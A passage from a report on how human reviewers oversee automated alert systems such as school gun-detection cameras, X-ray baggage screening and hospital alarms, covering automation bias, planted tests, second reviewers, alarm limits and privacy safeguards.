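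Skitka reduced commission errors by teaching participants about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Those participants followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but their omission errors did not fall. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. A vendor's "please verify" label on an alert is therefore unlikely to do much.

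For gun alerts, training could include images of umbrellas and snack bags that the software flagged as guns, and videos in which it missed a visible gun. The examples of missed guns matter most for guards and teachers, since a reviewer who sees only alerts cannot notice a miss. Both experiments tested people on the day they were trained, so an employer would have to find out how often to repeat the training.

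### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows the operator how confident the system is, while a binary alarm shows only "danger" or "safe". In principle, grading lets operators save their effort for uncertain cases. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared the two kinds of alarm in a study of 18 students, who searched images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items. These items appeared in 30% of the bags. The graded alarm added "warning" and "possible safe" for uncertain cases.

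When the system was right 70% or 80% of the time, the type of alarm made no significant difference. When it was right 90% of the time, students did worse with the graded alarm. Their average sensitivity, a measure of how well they told dangerous bags from harmless ones, was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone.

The graded alarm gave the students more information than the simple one. Zhou set up the 90% reliable system so that a "danger" message would be right about 79% of the time with the simple alarm and 89% with the graded one. The students may have overruled the uncertain messages too often. There were only six students at each level of reliability, so the result is a reason to test graded alarms before using them rather than to reject them.

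Graded labels would be even harder to interpret for guns. Even at the highest threshold in the first section's invented example, a label reading "danger" would be wrong 125 times out of 126. A more accurate label would state how often similar alerts have been right, such as "about 1 in 100 alerts like this one has turned out to be a gun".

Zhou also tested a version that hid every bag the system classified as safe, which is essentially how alert-based monitoring works. At 90% reliability, students rated this version the most reliable of the three, although it would have hidden three of every 30 forbidden items.

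### Planted tests

Most airports worldwide test X-ray screeners during their ordinary work. As Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, the X-ray machine adds an artificial but realistic picture of a threat to the image of a real bag. If the screener does not report it in time, a message reveals the miss. Messages also appear when the screener finds the planted item or reports a threat where the machine had planted none.

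Planted tests let managers measure how many threats each screener misses. They also make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. There is some experimental evidence that this helps. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short retraining periods, with frequent targets and full feedback, helped people keep a good threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. This suggests that a reviewer might benefit from a few minutes of practice images at the start of a shift.

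In the hypothetical gun-detection system, planting one gun a day would raise the share of alerts that show a gun from about 0.1% to 9%. These tests would also measure how often the reviewer misses a gun, but slowly. A reviewer who caught all 100 guns planted over 100 days could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

The tests also carry risks. The software must stop a confirmed test from reaching the police. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted images, or see a real gun and assume it is a test, since tests would outnumber real guns by about a hundred to one. Reviewers should have to respond to tests and real guns in exactly the same way, and learn only afterwards which they had seen.

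### A second reviewer

The single reviewer in the invented example makes the wrong decision on 1% of false alerts and 1% of true alerts. The table shows the effect over 100 days of adding a second reviewer with the same error rates.

| Second reviewer | False alerts confirmed | True alerts confirmed | Confirmed alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one who always copies the first | 10 | 0.94 | 1 in 12 |
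| Copies half the time and otherwise judges independently | 5 | 0.94 | 1 in 6 |
| Independent, and both must confirm | 0.1 | 0.93 | 9 in 10 |
| Independent, and either can confirm | 20 | 0.95 | 1 in 22 |

If a second reviewer copies the first reviewer's judgment even half the time, most of the benefit of a second review is lost. The rule for combining the two judgments matters just as much. If either reviewer alone can trigger a response, adding the second doubles the number of false alerts that get through. Baltimore County in effect had this arrangement, because the principal could still report an alert to the police after central staff had canceled it.

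Experiments give no reason to assume that two people will judge independently. Pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight experiment, but they shared one display and only one of them pressed the buttons. Skitka also cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone, apparently because each person made less effort when others shared the task. A school should want reviewers to work separately, without seeing each other's answers, but neither experiment tested that arrangement.

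Ideally, the second reviewer would also have different evidence, such as a live view from another camera or a colleague who can look down the corridor. A second reviewer adds a salary and a few seconds of delay. Requiring both people to confirm raises the share of detected guns that reviewers dismiss from 1% to roughly 2%. The two will sometimes disagree, so somebody must have the final say.

### Organisational measures

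Few researchers have tested organisational measures in controlled experiments. For each measure, the table lists the failure it could address, the main support for it and its drawbacks.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One current status for every alert | The Kenwood principal acted on a cancelled alert | Incident | A wrong cancellation misleads everyone |
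| Cancellations that reach every recipient | Police officers drove to Kenwood without knowing of the cancellation | Incident | Recipients must confirm that they have seen it |
| A named decision-maker | Staff on an Essex ward did not know who should respond | Witness evidence | Someone must cover every shift |
| A limit on alerts per operator | Nurses faced hundreds of alarms a day | Field studies and industrial standards | More staff or fewer alerts |
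| Checks that do not depend on alerts | A bedroom camera cannot see into the bathroom | Experiments on omission errors, and incidents | Staff time |
| Logs of reasons | A technician in Aurora kept no record of calls | Incident | Writing time, and closer monitoring of staff |
| Audits of missed events | Readers did not notice that X-ray software was missing more cancers | Experiment showing the problem, not the remedy | Staged tests |
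| Authority to switch the system off | Staff keep using a detector that has become unreliable | Judgment | Nobody may be watching afterwards |

The software would send each recipient a link to a single record instead of a separate copy, so that everyone sees the alert's current status. The record would show whether the alert was unreviewed, confirmed or cancelled, and who had decided and when. The status would stay visible when someone enlarged the image. If anyone had already called the police, the person who cancelled the alert would also have to call the dispatcher and wait for an acknowledgement, because changing the record would not recall officers already on their way. Someone with new evidence, such as a teacher who has seen a gun, must be able to reopen the alert.

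Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight must be deliberately assigned to people trained for it. The named decision-maker should therefore be a person on that day's rota, not "the safety team", and should have a deputy and a rule for what happens if neither answers.

Industrial plants already have standards for limiting alarms. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, reserve the word "alarm" for something that needs a timely response from an operator. For each alarm, the plant should record the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the right response and the time available. ISA-18.2 suggests that about 150 alarms a day is probably acceptable for one operator's position and that about 300 is the most manageable. The San Francisco intensive care units produced 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nurse covering two beds would be exposed to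 374 a day, which is above that limit.

These figures come from control rooms and may not suit people who judge images. Operators may also need a limit on how long they work without a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of airport screeners in which detection of planted threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A school with ten alerts a day does not have a high workload, but a vendor's monitoring centre serving 100 such schools would receive 1,000 alerts a day.

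Missed events are the hardest to audit. In the invented system, there is one missed gun in about two billion silent scenes, so someone checking 1,000 of these scenes at random every day would find a missed gun on average about once every 5,500 years. A school could learn much more by having someone walk past the cameras with a replica gun when the building is empty and the police know about the test. Three misses in sixty walks would suggest a miss rate of 5%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Staff should repeat some walks after every software update or camera change, and should check the footage whenever they find a weapon by other means. Hospital staff should likewise examine the monitor's record whenever a patient deteriorates without an alarm.

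Logs should record why an operator made an unusual decision. If every alert required a written reason, operators would soon use stock phrases. It would be more sensible to require a reason only when someone overrides a colleague, reopens an alert or acts on a cancelled one. The system should automatically record the time and the evidence shown on the screen.

Giving staff the authority to switch a system off is safe only if a replacement is ready. The school or hospital should decide in advance what would justify a shutdown, such as a failed series of test walks, and who would then patrol or visit the rooms. It should also treat this authority separately from the power to silence a single alarm, which the Boston hospital reasonably restricted after a patient's death. Everyone who relies on the system should be able to see that it is off, and the shutdown should expire unless someone renews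 it.

### Interfaces and work that people can sustain

Researchers have recently studied what makes oversight bearable as a job, since a bored operator is unlikely to stay careful. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted to know exactly what their job was, understand how the AI reached its marks, contribute something meaningful, and be able to consult colleagues.

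*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections changed anything. After the researchers altered the interface, a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors created a sense of community that they valued. The tutors still doubted whether their work mattered. The lecturer had used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and the researchers concluded that interface design could not resolve this doubt.

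Both studies examined how people experienced the work, not whether they caught more errors, and neither involved danger. The findings still suggest an inexpensive measure, telling reviewers what happened after each alert they confirmed or cancelled. For example, the Omnilert reviewer who forwarded the Kenwood image should learn that it showed a bag of crisps. But frequent feedback can also make people more reluctant to report rare targets, so it would be wise to combine it with planted tests. Letting reviewers choose their cases, as the tutors did, would not suit urgent alerts, but it could suit reviews of old ones.

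### Protecting the people on camera

Making operators more attentive does not make monitoring less intrusive. Choosing measures that reduce intrusion depends mostly on judgments about rights and dignity, although organisations can still check whether those measures work.

The simplest measure is to collect less video. A hospital can use a sensor that detects someone leaving a bed instead of a camera, or blur the image until a staff member gives a reason to see it clearly. A school can process video inside the building and send out only the few seconds around an alert. Reviewers then have less to judge by, however. If an image is too blurred to show whether a patient is breathing, staff have to go to the room, which perhaps they should do anyway on a psychiatric ward.

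Short retention limits how footage can be used later, but it can also destroy evidence, as with the bedroom recordings that CNTW's system deletes after a day. An organisation could delete footage that triggered no alert almost immediately, but keep footage of an alert that led to a search, a stop or an injury until the deadline for complaints has passed. It would preserve that footage at once if anyone asked. Deleting footage that triggered no alert makes missed events harder to find, which is another reason to run staged tests with people who have agreed to take part.

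Under a ban on secondary use, a school cannot use cameras installed to find guns to record who was late for class, and a vendor cannot train its next product on images of pupils without separate permission. The buyer has to put the ban in the contract and limit access technically, because the temptation to reuse the footage grows once the cameras are in place. With fewer images of false alerts, the vendor may take longer to correct them. The ban should also cover recordings meant for coaching operators, who will have a reason to hide their mistakes if managers use the recordings to punish them.

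People can complain only if they know what happened. Anyone searched by staff or stopped by police because of an alert should receive a written note with the alert's number, the reason and the name of someone outside the monitoring team who can investigate. On a psychiatric ward, a patient should be able to ask who viewed the camera's images and when. The investigator needs access to the image and the log, and the power to correct any record that still describes the person as a suspect. A privacy policy, such as the one Omnilert cited for withholding the Kenwood image, should not prevent a monitored person from seeing the evidence against them, although the organisation may need to blur other people in the picture first.
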